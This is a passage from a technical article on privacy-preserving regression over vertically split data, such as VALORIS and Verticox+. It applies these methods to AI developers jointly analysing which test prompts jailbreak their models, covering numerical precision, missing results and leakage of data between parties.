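The error falls by 86% with every exchange because B's and C's variables are only moderately correlated. Stronger correlations slow the process. In a simulation with nine correlated variables split between two parties, van Kesteren and colleagues needed several hundred rounds. For logistic regression, the parties also update the weights as they go. The main obstacle for AI developers is that B and C both need A's outcome column for fitting, and this column lists the prompts that break A's model.

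Other iterative methods use a central server. In *Data Privatization in Vertical Federated Learning with Client-wise Missing Problem* (2025), every party sends its part of the prediction to the server in each round, and the server combines the parts and returns what the parties need for the next round. VERTIGO-CI, a method for logistic regression with confidence intervals, uses Gram matrices instead, but it gives every party the outcome and often lets the parties reconstruct one another's variables.

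### Logistic regression in one exchange

*VALORIS*, published in March 2026, keeps the outcome with its owner and needs only one message in each direction. Ordinary logistic regression estimates one coefficient per variable. *VALORIS* instead solves an equivalent "dual" problem with one unknown per item. The variables enter this problem only through the Gram matrix, which measures how similar each pair of items is. The developers' Gram matrices add up to the Gram matrix for all the variables, so A can solve the dual problem without seeing anyone else's variables.

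The equivalence requires a small penalty on large coefficients. The method maximises the average log-likelihood minus λ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients, including the intercept, with variables standardised. The default λ is 0.000005. The method is called lossless because its estimates approach those of ordinary logistic regression as λ approaches zero. This holds only if the ordinary estimates exist, and they may not when breaks are rare.

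For the example, the procedure has five steps.

**1. Centring and scaling.** B subtracts its column's average from each score and divides by the column's standard deviation. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so a high score becomes 2.0 and a low score becomes −0.5. C does the same with its types and happens to get the same two values.

**2. Gram matrices.** B multiplies the standardised values for every pair of prompts. A pair of high-scoring prompts gets 4, a mixed pair gets −1, and a pair of low-scoring prompts gets 0.25. If B held several variables, it would sum the products across them. B and C each send A the resulting 1,000 by 1,000 table, called a Gram matrix, and A adds the two tables.

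**3. The dual problem.** A codes its outcomes as *y* = 1 for a break and −1 otherwise. With *K* for the summed table, it finds the values α₁ to αₙ, each between 0 and 1, that minimise

J(α) = (1 / 2λn²) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ(Kᵢⱼ + 1) + (1/n) Σᵢ [ αᵢ log αᵢ + (1 − αᵢ) log(1 − αᵢ) ].

The added 1 accounts for the intercept. At the solution, αᵢ is the probability that the regression gives to the outcome that did not happen. For a high-scoring prompt of type X, that is 0.848 if the prompt broke A's model and 0.152 if it didn't. Multiplying αᵢ by yᵢ therefore gives the regression's error on prompt i.

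**4. Coefficients.** A multiplies B's own Gram matrix by the list of errors, divides by *nλ* and sends B the result, which has one number per prompt:

c = K⁽ᴮ⁾(αy) / (nλ).

Each number is B's contribution to the log-odds for that prompt, measured from the average. B receives about 0.397 for every high-scoring prompt and −0.099 for every low-scoring one. Before standardisation, a high score was 0.8 above the average, so B divides 0.397 by 0.8 to get its coefficient, 0.50. If B held several variables, it would solve a set of linear equations. C receives a separate list and finds its own coefficient in the same way.

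**5. Standard errors.** These require the inverse of the information matrix,

I = (1/n) XᵀVX,

where *X* now holds a column of 1s and everyone's standardised variables, and *V* holds the weights *p*(1 − *p*). A knows the weights but not the variables, while B and C know only their own variables. A result called the Woodbury identity separates the two. For a small number η, by default 10⁻⁷, and with E for the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere,

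(I + ηE)⁻¹ = (1/η)E − (1/η²) XᵀS⁻¹X, with S = nV⁻¹ + (1/η)(K + 1),

where the last 1 again means adding 1 to every entry of *K*. A can compute all of *S*⁻¹ from the weights and the Gram matrices. It sends this to B, who completes the calculation with its own standardised column *x*:

standard error = (1/s) √( (1/n) [ 1/η − xᵀS⁻¹x / η² ] ),

where *s* is the standard deviation from step 1. The answer is 0.37, and 0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.37 gives the interval for the log-odds. Before sending *S*⁻¹, A adds a random-looking matrix that B's column multiplies by zero. This is the same device as in the secure matrix product, here used to hide *S*⁻¹ without changing B's result.

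Very small values of λ and η require very precise arithmetic. In step 4, the errors would cancel completely against B's column if the fit were unpenalised. With the penalty, they leave a remainder of about 0.001, which A divides by *nλ*, or 0.005, to recover the coefficient. In step 5, B subtracts about 9,999,979 from 10,000,000 and uses the difference of 21. If λ and η were much smaller, rounding errors would obscure both the remainder and the difference. The method can therefore come arbitrarily close to the pooled analysis in theory, but the computer's precision limits how close it can get in practice.

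### How close it comes

*VALORIS* reports two comparisons with ordinary logistic regression on real data:

| | Kidney patients | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 97 | 13,677 |
| Outcome | Kidney failure within two years | Death |
| Explanatory variables | 8 | 11 |
| Data holders | 2 | 3 |
| Largest difference | 0.0000941 | 0.000161 |
| Average difference | 0.0000303 | 0.0000165 |

Both the coefficients and the standard errors differ from those in the pooled analysis. In the *VALORIS* supplement, the coefficient for cancer in the hospital records is 0.8814, compared with 0.8815 in the pooled analysis, and its standard error is 0.0716. An error in the fourth decimal place is negligible compared with that standard error, but it is still millions of times larger than the error Her and colleagues found for linear regression, which involves no penalty.

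Both tests ran on a single computer, and the hospital records came from one database that the researchers divided into three. The tests therefore confirm the mathematics and the software but do not test how the method works between organisations. The outcomes AI developers would study are also often much rarer than kidney failure.

### How it scales

A Gram matrix has an entry for every pair of items, so its size grows with the square of the number of items. At eight bytes per entry:

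| Items | Entries | Size of one matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts | 1 million | 8 megabytes |
| 13,677 hospital records | 187 million | 1.5 gigabytes |
| 100,000 accounts | 10 billion | 80 gigabytes |
| 11.4 million accounts | 130 trillion | 1 petabyte |

B and C each send A one such matrix, and A sends each of them one back. For 100,000 accounts, the four matrices total 320 gigabytes, or half that if the developers use the matrices' symmetry. A's computing time grows even faster, because inverting *S* takes work proportional to the cube of the number of items. If A's computer needed a tenth of a second for 1,000 prompts, it would need more than a day for 100,000 accounts. AI developers have computers that can handle this, though many hospitals do not. But a regression on all the accounts that Anthropic banned in half a year, the last row of the table, would be infeasible.

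Much of this volume is redundant. B could mix its standardised variables with a random rotation and send A the mixed columns. The rotation cancels when A computes the Gram matrix, so A gets the same matrix. For ten variables and 100,000 accounts, B would send 8 megabytes instead of 80 gigabytes. The published algorithm does not do this, and A would need a different way to handle *S* if it did. With only one variable, a rotation can only reverse the sign, so a Gram matrix made from a single column, as in the example, reveals everything about that column except its sign.

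Developers could also fit the model to a sample of accounts. In logistic regression, A can keep every account it has banned and a random tenth of the others, and every coefficient except the intercept still estimates the same quantity. The standard errors would grow only a little if bans were rare. But A has to tell B and C which accounts to include, and A is more likely to have banned an account on that list than an average account.

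### Running times on PopMedNet

PopMedNet, the health networks' file transfer system, gives some idea of what regression between real organisations involves. Its best-documented results are for a horizontal partition. Her and colleagues ran three kinds of regression on 5,452 surgery patients at three sites:

| Regression | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 7 minutes |
| Logistic | 6 | 15 minutes |
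| Cox | 6 | 17 minutes |

Moving files took 89% of the time in each round. Calculations took an average of 8 seconds at the sites and 4 at the analysis centre.

Regression should take longer on a vertical partition than on a horizontal one. According to *Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis of Vertically Partitioned Data Facilitated by PopMedNet*, the parties may have to send matrices with a row and a column for every patient, rather than for every variable. More of the steps also have to happen in sequence. To compensate, the researchers changed PopMedNet so that it can transfer several files at once and sites can send files directly to each other. Sending them through the analysis centre had doubled the transfer time. The paper gives no running times for vertical regression.

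Kent and Samizo wrote vdra, a software package for vertical regression, to work with PopMedNet. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *vdra* page, linear regression on a few thousand items can take tens of minutes, and Cox regression on hundreds of thousands or millions can take hours. In an example with 5,740 simulated patients, vertical logistic regression needed seven rounds. Its coefficients matched those from ordinary software to the four digits shown, and its standard errors were within 0.00002.

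Any of these running times would be acceptable for 1,000 prompts, but approvals could take much longer. When Her and colleagues asked organisations in the Sentinel network about automating file transfers, six were willing, one needed approval from its technical board, and eight refused. AI developers sending information about safety failures to competitors would probably also want someone to check every outgoing file. If each check took a day, seven rounds with a message in each direction would take two weeks, while a single exchange would take two days. This difference in approval time is a stronger reason than computing speed to prefer VALORIS to the iterative methods, at least for test sets of a few thousand prompts.

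### Time until the first jailbreak

A pass/fail result ignores how long a model held out. A could instead run each attack repeatedly, for up to 100 attempts, and record the attempt on which it first worked. Some attacks will never work within the limit, so all A knows is that they would need more than 100 attempts. Cox regression can use these incomplete results. It models the chance that an attack succeeds at a given moment, if it has not done so already, as

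h(t) = h₀(t) × exp( β₁ × (high score) + β₂ × (type X) ),

where *h*₀ is a baseline that can take any shape. If β₁ were 0.50, high-scoring attacks would succeed at 1.65 times the rate of other attacks of the same type throughout the test.

Verticox, an earlier vertical method, requires every party to know the outcomes. *Verticox+* (van Daalen, Smits and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with the masked inner product that van Daalen also uses for counting overlaps. For each event time, the outcome holder makes a column with a 1 for every item that had its event then and a 0 for the rest. It multiplies this column privately by each party's variables, with another party as the helper. These products don't change during fitting, so the parties compute them only once. They then exchange intermediate results with a central server in each round, as in the original method. In the jailbreak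 example, A would run the server because it holds the outcomes.

With 100 patient records and three parties, the preparation took about 6 seconds. The largest difference from a pooled Cox regression was 0.00018 after 100 rounds and 83 seconds of fitting, and about 5 × 10⁻⁹ after 500 rounds and 245 seconds. The parties ran on one machine, so these times exclude network delays, which would add up over hundreds of rounds. The server's work grows with the cube of the number of records. van Daalen and colleagues tested at most 500 records, half the number of prompts in the example.

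## Where the split analysis departs from the pooled one

Researchers who call a split analysis equivalent to the pooled one may mean that it uses the same formula, gives the same digits, or leads to the same conclusion. The same formula can give different digits if a computer rounds, approximates or stops early. The importance of that difference depends on the standard error. In the regression of A's breaks on B's scores and C's attack types, the default penalty in VALORIS shifts B's coefficient of 0.50 by about 0.00014. The coefficient's standard error is 0.37, so the shift could change whether it is significant at the 5% level only if the pooled result lay within 0.0004 standard errors of the cut-off.

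Conclusions can also differ when predictions agree. Smajlović, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Secure distributed multiple imputation enables missing data inference for private data proprietors*, compared their secure software with a standard tool. They counted a discrepancy when a variable that was significant in the standard analysis was not significant or had the opposite sign in the secure one, so the count leaves out variables that were significant only in the secure analysis. In a 17-variable model of deaths in intensive care, they found five discrepancies, although the two analyses ranked patients by risk almost equally well. Their own unencrypted program had six, so encryption was probably not the main cause. Developers who want intervals and tests therefore need to know how closely a method reproduces coefficients and standard errors, and its predictive accuracy is weak evidence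 of that.

### Rounding, approximation and early stopping

The two small constants in VALORIS, λ and η, each introduce a bias that shrinks as the constant gets smaller. With λ at 0.0005, B's coefficient would be about 0.48 instead of the pooled value of 0.50. With λ at its default of 0.000005, the coefficient matches the pooled value to three decimal places.

Reducing λ further makes B's coefficient harder to compute accurately. In the example, dividing by *nλ* already multiplies any inaccuracy in A's list of errors by 200, so *VALORIS* ties its stopping rule to λ. To guarantee that B's coefficient is within 0.0001 of the exact penalised value, A has to continue until the length of the gradient, which is zero at the solution, falls below about 4 × 10⁻¹². Reducing λ tenfold makes this limit ten times stricter, and eventually rounding errors alone exceed it.

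Making η smaller enlarges the two numbers that B subtracts to get its standard error. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so fewer are left for the difference of about 21:

| η | Size of the numbers subtracted | Reliable digits in the result, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ (default) | 10 million | 10 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 100 billion | 6 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 quadrillion | 2 |

Inverting the matrix *S* loses some of these digits first. The sensitivity tests in *VALORIS* varied λ, η and the stopping tolerance, and included a case in which only 2% of items had the outcome. For each setting, the errors stayed about the same size within a range around the default, but much smaller values could make the results worse.

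Many jailbreak rates are below 2%, and the penalty has more effect on rare outcomes. In a model with no explanatory variables, the default λ shifts the log-odds of a break by 0.0004 at a 4% break rate, 0.001 at 2% and 0.035 at 0.1%. With 1,000 prompts, the standard errors are 0.16, 0.23 and 1.0, so these shifts are harmless.

Methods that fit the regression under encryption or secret sharing handle addition and multiplication well, but the logistic curve needs an exponential, so programmers often approximate the curve with a polynomial. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters for a prompt with a 50% chance of working, but it is almost a third of the 1.7% rate predicted for a low-scoring prompt of type Y. *EVA-S2PLoR* (2025), a two-party method, computes the curve about 10 orders of magnitude more precisely than most such systems. It reports classification accuracy within about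 0.5% of an unencrypted model, but accuracy is a weak test for rare failures, because a model that predicted "no break" for every prompt would be 96% accurate for A.

Smajlović and colleagues approximate the curve and stop after a preset number of steps, whether or not the estimates have settled. In one simulation with 5,000 people and a yes-or-no variable missing for half of them, the bias in the coefficients was 0.060, compared with 0.004 for the standard tool. This error is small relative to the true coefficients, which were all 1, but far larger than the errors in VALORIS.

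Developers cannot compare a private result with the pooled one on their real data without pooling the data. They can first test the full procedure on public results, such as those of public models, by splitting the columns, running the procedure and comparing every coefficient and standard error with those from the pooled analysis.

### When no prompt of some type works

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 prompts belong to a third type, Z, and that all 40 breaks of A's model come from the other 900. Ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate for type Z, because the fit keeps improving as the coefficient falls towards minus infinity. Statisticians call this separation. Software for the pooled analysis usually warns of it or returns a very large standard error. The proof that VALORIS is lossless assumes no separation, as the *VALORIS* supplement states.

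With a penalty there is always a finite answer. For this example, the VALORIS equations reduce to

*p* = −λ log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ),

where *p* is the predicted break rate for type Z. The number of prompts does not appear. At the default λ, the rate is 0.005% whether A's model withstood 100 prompts of type Z or 10,000. The coefficient is −6.8, and it would be −9.0 with a λ ten times smaller and −11.1 with one a hundred times smaller. Its size therefore reflects the penalty and says almost nothing about how safe the model is.

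Two established alternatives give usable answers:

| Method | Coefficient for type Z | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | No finite estimate | – | – |
| VALORIS, default λ | −6.8 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| Firth's method | −2.2 | 0.11 | 0.017 |
| Exact logistic regression | No finite estimate | 0 to 0.85 (95% interval) | 0.027 |

The standard error in VALORIS would be about 14, which explains the large p-value. A reader who looked only at that p-value would conclude there is no evidence of a difference, but the other two methods give moderate evidence that type Z works less often.

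Exact logistic regression holds the total number of breaks fixed at 40 and calculates how often none of them would fall among the 100 type Z prompts by chance. This probability is 1.4%, and including the equally unlikely results in the other direction brings the p-value to 2.7%. The review by Domingue and colleagues includes a vertical version of this method, but only for two parties.

The penalty in Firth's method depends on how much information the data contain, so the analyst has no constant to choose. With a single yes-or-no variable, the method amounts to adding half a prompt to each cell of the two-by-two table, which gives an odds ratio of (0.5/100.5) / (40.5/860.5), or 0.11. There appears to be no published vertical version, but the method needs only one extra quantity for each prompt, its leverage, which measures how strongly the prompt can influence the fit. A could calculate the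 leverages from the Gram matrices it receives in VALORIS, so a vertical version looks feasible, though it would need testing. For a single yes-or-no variable, the developers need neither extension, because the overlap counts fill in the table and both methods can be calculated from it.

To detect separation in a larger model, A can refit the model with λ ten times smaller. The predicted log-odds usually barely change, but in the example those for type Z fall by about 2. A must do this before deleting the Gram matrices, which it can access only temporarily. The developers should also fix the penalty before they see any results, because choosing it from sparse data gives unstable estimates.

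If C's 0s and 1s are an explanatory variable and C's model never breaks, the column's standard deviation is zero and C cannot divide by it. Pooled software would typically drop the column. In the split analysis, C has to withdraw it, which reveals to the others that it is constant. A single break avoids the division by zero but leaves a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.22 for C's actual 50 breaks. The accuracy guarantee in VALORIS weakens in proportion, so the same stopping tolerance allows an error seven times as large.

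If A's own model never breaks, VALORIS predicts a rate of 0.005% for every prompt, again regardless of how many prompts there are. A should report the exact upper limit of 0.37% instead.

### Results that a developer leaves out

Suppose B withholds its results for 20 of the 60 prompts that broke its model. B's measured rate is then 40 out of 980, or 4.1%, with an interval from 2.8% to 5.3% that excludes the true 6.0%. If 8 of the 20 also broke A's model, McNemar's statistic for A and B falls from 8.0 to 1.7, and its p-value rises from 0.005 to about 0.19. A pooled analysis of the same incomplete columns would give the same wrong results.

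Whether a statistical method can correct for this depends on why the results are missing. Results are missing completely at random if, say, a server failed during the test. They are missing at random if the reason is something the analysts can see, as when B runs only half of the type X prompts to save money. Counting each type X result twice then corrects B's rate. Results that B withholds because its model failed are missing not at random, and analysts can't tell from the remaining data how many of the missing results are failures.

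The simplest approach is to keep only the items for which every party has data, as both of the VALORIS applications do. With many parties, this can discard nearly all the data. *Enterprise Profit Prediction Using Multiple Data Sources with Missing Values* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used records from five institutions on 166,207 small businesses, but only 96 appeared in all five. Filling the gaps with averages was no better, since it gave most coefficients different signs from the other methods. The paper's method alternates between estimating the missing values from the current regression and refitting the regression.

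That method assumes that variables held by different institutions are uncorrelated. A's and B's jailbreak results have a correlation of 0.49, so the method would not suit a regression that uses both as explanatory variables. Its convergence proof also assumes that values are missing completely at random, which is doubtful even for the firms. A firm with no penalties has no record at the law-enforcement agency, so whether a record is missing depends on the firm's penalties.

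Deng, Jiang and Long (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Vertically Partitioned Incomplete Data*, adapted two standard remedies for missing data. Weighting counts complete records more heavily if they resemble the incomplete ones. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with random but plausible values and combines the results. The researchers tested both methods on 31,918 stroke patients after deleting one score for about 45% of them. Split and pooled weighting gave identical estimates to three decimal places, but neither detected the effect of a previous stroke on the time to a brain scan, which was significant in the full data. Keeping only complete records was worse, because it reversed the sign of the difference between men and women. Split imputation preserved both findings.

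In one simulation, a few items had extremely large weights. With 1,000 items, 95% intervals from split weighting contained the true value only 61% to 71% of the time, compared with 72% to 76% for pooled weighting. The split version estimates its weights with a penalised logistic regression, which may explain the gap. Intervals from split imputation contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time, so split imputation is the better choice where its assumptions hold.

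The software of Smajlović and colleagues does imputation on secret-shared data. They tested it on a horizontal partition but state that it also works on a vertical one. Another approach, in *Data Privatization in Vertical Federated Learning with Client-wise Missing Problem*, is to generate artificial records that imitate the real ones, with random noise for privacy. Each method needs an assumption about the gaps:

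| Method | Why values may be missing | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Complete items only | Completely at random | Enough complete items |
| Tang and colleagues | Completely at random | Normally distributed variables, uncorrelated between parties; complete outcomes |
| Deng and colleagues | At random | All parties see the outcome |
| Smajlović and colleagues | At random | All parties see which entries are missing |
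| *Data Privatization in Vertical Federated Learning with Client-wise Missing Problem* | Completely at random or at random, in separate versions | Noise in the data; complete outcomes |

None of these would recover B's 20 withheld breaks. The requirement that all parties see which entries are missing would even harm B, because its missing entries would show the others which prompts break its model. *Deep Latent Variable Model based Vertical Federated Learning with Flexible Alignment* (2025) does include tests on data missing not at random, but it measures predictive accuracy and not the quality of intervals.

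For a simple rate, the developers can avoid assumptions about the missing results by calculating the rate twice, counting them all first as refusals and then as breaks. B's rate is then between 4.0% and 6.0%, before allowing for chance. The developers could also agree in advance to count every missing result as a break. B would then gain nothing by withholding failures, and a developer with a genuine server fault would have a good reason to rerun the prompts.

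### Looking for odd records

An analyst with pooled data can sort the file, find a score of 90 where every other score is between 0 and 1, and correct it. In a split analysis no one sees the whole file, so the developers have to find such errors indirectly. Each developer can check its own column for impossible values, duplicates and gaps, and dummy rows can reveal misaligned columns, as described earlier.

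The *VALORIS* supplement shows that A can calculate the predicted log-odds for every prompt, so A can also list the prompts that fit the regression worst. In the example, these are the 12 low-scoring prompts of type Y that broke A's model despite a predicted rate of 1.7%. All the developers have the prompts, so A can read these 12 and look for something they share, such as a technique that C's classification missed. If the data covered user accounts instead of prompts, A would see only its own records of those users.

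A can also find some of B's data errors without seeing B's scores. If B enters 90 instead of 0.9 for one prompt, that prompt's diagonal entry in B's Gram matrix is about 998, while the average diagonal entry is 1. A can then ask B to check that row. A can use leverages to find errors that are spread over several variables.

Checking whether the model omits something important takes another joint computation. A subtracts the predicted rates from its 0s and 1s, and the developers use the masked or encrypted inner product to multiply the differences by a column that the model does not include. Columns already in the model cannot reveal an omission this way, because the fit makes their predicted and actual totals match almost exactly. To test whether high scores matter more for type X, the developers would also need the product of B's and C's columns. In the example, the model predicts 15.2 breaks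 among high-scoring prompts of type X and the actual number is 15, so there is no sign of a problem.

Karr and colleagues designed a protocol for regression diagnostics based on secure matrix products, but Deng and colleagues note that it requires heavy communication and computation when many institutions take part. Software such as that of Smajlović and colleagues reveals only the final coefficients, so nobody can inspect a list of predictions. Its users would have to choose their diagnostic checks in advance and build them into the secure computation, whereas in VALORIS, A can look through its predictions for problems that nobody expected.

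## What the exchanged messages reveal

A can use the Gram matrix to spot errors in B's scores because these intermediate numbers carry information about single items. According to Domingue and colleagues, Statistics Canada and Quebec's statistics institute therefore don't assume that data stay private just because they aren't shared directly. For 13 of the 30 methods that Domingue and colleagues reviewed, the articles mention that a party might reconstruct records from the messages but don't assess the risk in depth.

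### Records rebuilt by division

VERTIGO-CI, the logistic regression method that shares the outcome with every party, is the clearest case of such a reconstruction. Domingue, Ethier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting VERTIGO and VERTIGO-CI* that the method's coordinating centre can rebuild every record with simple matrix operations.

The leak comes from calculating the standard errors, which requires the weight *p*(1 − *p*) for each item, where *p* is the predicted chance of the outcome. Each party multiplies its own values by the square roots of these weights and sends the products to the centre. If the centre knows the weights, it can divide by their square roots to recover the original values. Suppose the model predicts a 15.2% chance of a break for a prompt that B's classifier scored 0.9. The weight is 0.129 and its square root is 0.359, so B sends 0.323. The centre divides 0.323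 by 0.359 and gets 0.9.

The centre knows the weights. While fitting the model, it calculates a value α for each item, which is the probability the model gives to the outcome that did not happen. According to the paper's supplement, *Additional file 1*, α(1 − α) equals *p*(1 − *p*), so the centre can calculate the weights without knowing the outcomes. If a column contains only 0s and 1s, the centre can recover it without dividing, because every 0 arrives as a 0 and any other value must be a 1.

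The original VERTIGO, which gives estimates without intervals, has no such step. But if a party holds only binary variables and shares its estimates, the centre may still be able to recover that party's data. The logistic regression in D-CLEF, one of the two software platforms the review found, is probably VERTIGO-CI, because it also uses a coordinating centre and shares the outcome.

### Leaks from encrypted regression

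Even when messages are encrypted, a party can learn too much from the numbers it is allowed to decrypt. *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2021) examines FATE, a widely used framework for training models on split data. In FATE's vertical regression, the parties exchange encrypted numbers and an outside arbiter holds the key. In every round, the arbiter decrypts each party's gradient, which the party uses to adjust its coefficients. The gradient has one number per variable, calculated by multiplying each item's value for that variable by the item's prediction error and adding up the results.

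These sums are equations that a party can solve. Suppose B fits the model on a batch of two prompts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and lengths of 1 and 2 paragraphs. The model predicts a 5% chance of a break for each, and only the first broke A's model. The errors, prediction minus result, are −0.95 and 0.05. B receives −0.84 for the scores and −0.85 for the lengths:

0.9*e*₁ + 0.3*e*₂ = −0.84

*e*₁ + 2*e*₂ = −0.85

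The only solution is *e*₁ = −0.95 and *e*₂ = 0.05. Only a break gives a negative error, so B now knows A's results for both prompts.

This works whenever B has at least as many variables as the batch has items. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (2022) analyses this weakness in a class of open-source frameworks that compute gradients this way. It finds that an honest-but-curious party can recover the other side's outcomes, or a single variable, if the batches are small enough. A party that breaks the protocol by sending extra encrypted numbers can succeed with larger batches. The paper's remedy is to add random noise, which makes the estimates less accurate.

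For a statistical analysis, a simpler defence is to use all 1,000 prompts in every round, since B would then need 1,000 variables for the attack. Li and colleagues note that B could make up random columns to reach that number. The coefficients on those columns would shrink towards zero as the fit converged, so the final model would hardly change. The arbiter could still notice the extra columns, because it sees how many numbers B asks it to decrypt, and the developers could agree on a limit for that count.

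Li and colleagues also consider the reverse case, in which B holds the outcome and wants A's variables. By comparing two consecutive rounds, B can work out the product of A's Gram matrix and the list of errors. Enough rounds with different errors would give B the Gram matrix, the same table that *VALORIS* sends openly. If a party has *n* variables, an attacker with this matrix needs at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 further values to recover the rest. For ten variables on 1,000 prompts, the limit is 45 of the 10,000 values. For one variable, the attacker needs no further values but must still determine the sign.

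### Two levels of privacy

*VALORIS* separates two claims that other papers often merge. Privacy Level I means that no individual-level data leave the party that holds them. Privacy Level II means that nobody can uniquely recover an entry from the messages. For every entry, at least one other possible dataset must differ at that entry and produce the same messages. That dataset must also keep each variable's type, so a column of 0s and 1s can contain only 0s and 1s.

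The proof of Level II depends on several conditions:

- The parties follow the protocol, do not collude and have no outside information about the data.
- At least two parties contribute explanatory variables. The outcome holder can be one of them.
- The number of items exceeds *p*(*p* + 3)/2, where *p* is the number of explanatory variables. With 1,000 prompts, this allows up to 43.
- The outcome column contains at least two 1s and two 0s.
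- No value exactly equals its column's average, and no party has two variables with the same standardised value for one item.
- At least one continuous variable is held by someone other than the would-be attacker.

To protect the outcome, A also checks, before sending B anything, whether each entry in its outcome column could be flipped without contradicting B's estimates. A must solve one small linear programming problem per item, which can be slow for large datasets. All three *VALORIS* applications passed the check, and simulations in the supplement suggest that it usually succeeds with at least 100 items and no more than ten variables at the receiving party. If the check fails, A can try another solver or go ahead without the guarantee.

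Pass/fail results cannot supply the required continuous variable. In the example with B's high and low scores and C's two attack types, every explanatory variable is binary, so no guarantee applies. If C is the attacker, B could meet the requirement by using its exact scores. If B is the attacker, A or C would have to add a continuous variable of its own.

*VALORIS* explains why binary data are harder to protect. An attacker could in theory list every possible table of 0s and 1s, fit the regression to each one and keep those that match the published estimates. If only one matched, the attacker would have the data. The paper argues that the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that anyone can reconstruct the records, and that such a search would take a great deal of computing. The computing argument is convincing for brute-force search, since a single column of 1,000 entries has about 10³⁰¹ possible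 versions.

The published equations allow a much faster attack on this example, however. For the standard errors, A sends B the matrix *S*⁻¹ with a masking matrix added, and *VALORIS* proves that B cannot recover *S*⁻¹ from the sum. But if B multiplies the sum by its own standardised column *x*, the added matrix disappears and leaves *S*⁻¹*x*, which has one number for each prompt. In units of 10⁻¹⁰, the numbers are:

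| | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | 2.81 | 1.19 |
| **Low score** | −2.81 | −0.17 |

B knows which prompts have high scores, so it can sort all 1,000 prompts by C's types. If C's column held jailbreak results instead, B would learn which prompts break C's model. B has to compute these numbers to get its standard error, so rounding does not hide them.

When B has one column, the fix is simple. B needs only the number *xᵀS*⁻¹*x*, which A can calculate by multiplying *S*⁻¹ and B's Gram matrix entry by entry and adding the products. A would then send one number instead of a million. With several columns, B would need a small table, and that version would require its own privacy analysis.

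### Level II and a single pass/fail column

*VALORIS* states that sending a Gram matrix to the outcome holder satisfies Level II for any type of data. The example of a single column of jailbreak results shows that satisfying Level II can still provide little protection. The following test is derived from the published protocol, and nobody has reported such an attack on an AI developer.

Suppose B wants to explain why 60 prompts broke its model, and A's results are one of the explanatory variables. A's column has 40 breaks in 1,000, an average of 0.04. After standardisation, each break becomes 4.90 and every other entry becomes −0.20. A sends B the Gram matrix, whose diagonal holds the square of each prompt's value:

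- for a prompt that broke A's model, (1 − 0.04)/0.04, or about 24.0;
- for any other prompt, 0.04/(1 − 0.04), or about 0.04.

B therefore sees one value for 40 prompts and another for the remaining 960. Exactly two columns of 0s and 1s fit the table. One is A's real column, and the other has every entry flipped, so that A's model broke on 960 prompts and withstood 40. Level II holds because the two columns differ at every entry. But anyone who knows that breaks are rare can rule out the flipped column and read all 1,000 of A's results.

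*VALORIS* excludes outside information from its guarantee and lists knowledge of a variable's average as something to examine in particular applications. This exclusion removes most of the protection for AI developers, because outside testers publish jailbreak rates. Level II requires only that a second dataset be possible, however unlikely.

Deleting the matrix afterwards doesn't help much, because B could quickly copy the 1,000 diagonal entries during its temporary access. If B kept the matrix, it might not need outside information to choose between the two candidates. The *VALORIS* supplement shows that when a party has a single variable and discloses its coefficient, the coefficient's sign rules out one of them.

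A might try to hide its results among other variables. If those variables are also binary, the supplement shows that the only candidates are the same columns, reordered or mirrored, and the outcome holder could usually identify them by their rates. If A mixes binary and continuous variables, the supplement does not settle whether the outcome holder can separate the two kinds.

B can usually recover A's column of results if it records few breaks. Suppose A includes ten continuous variables alongside that column. From the Gram matrix, B can calculate the set of all weighted sums of A's eleven columns, though it doesn't know which column is which. B then picks 11 prompts at random. In 64% of such draws, none of the prompts broke A's model, so the results column has the same value on all 11. Ordinarily no other weighted sum does, apart from multiples of that column. B can therefore solve for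 the column and confirm the answer by checking that it takes only two values across the 1,000 prompts. If the first draw fails, B tries another.

*VALORIS* is a reasonable choice when the only sensitive pass/fail column is the outcome, because the outcome holder doesn't send a Gram matrix. If the regression includes results from several developers, the developers should compute overlap counts with masked or encrypted inner products instead.

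### Collusion

How much a protocol depends on the parties not colluding varies widely:

| Method | What others could learn about A | Who could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | Number of breaks | A's two neighbours in the ring, together |
| Secret-shared sum | Number of breaks | All the other developers, together |
| Masked inner product | Every result | B and the helper, together |
| Encrypted inner product, A holds the key | Every result | Nobody, unless they break the encryption |
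| Encrypted regression with an arbiter | Every value | Another party and the arbiter, together |
| *VALORIS*, A's results as an explanatory variable | Every result | The outcome holder, alone |

Li and colleagues show how B can learn A's data by colluding with the arbiter. With the arbiter's key, B can follow both A's coefficients and A's part of each prediction from round to round. Suppose A has one variable and its coefficient rises by 0.2. A's part of the prediction then rises by 0.2 for every prompt where the variable is 1 and stays the same where it is 0, so B can read the column from a single round. With ten variables, B would need about ten rounds in which the coefficients changed in different ways.

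The helper is a similar weak point in the masked inner product. Van Daalen and colleagues list reliance on a trusted third party and the possibility of a malicious party among the remaining practical concerns with Verticox+.

Collusion of this kind is also hard to detect, because two parties who compare their messages leave no trace in the computation, whereas a false column may contradict a developer's logs. Contracts can forbid collusion, but the harmed developer would rarely have evidence of a breach. A better safeguard is a method in which no small group can expose a developer. If decryption requires every party's key, as in the multiparty encryption described earlier, the others cannot decrypt A's numbers without A's help, though A still has to check what it is helping to decrypt.

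### Encryption that ages

The encrypted inner product needs no helper, but B can keep A's encrypted column and read it if someone breaks the encryption years later.

The security of Paillier encryption, a common choice for these protocols, depends on the difficulty of factoring. The public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can decrypt everything encrypted with that key. In the toy example with 3 and 5, finding them means factoring 15. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* gives the length of a real Paillier key as 2,048 bits or more.

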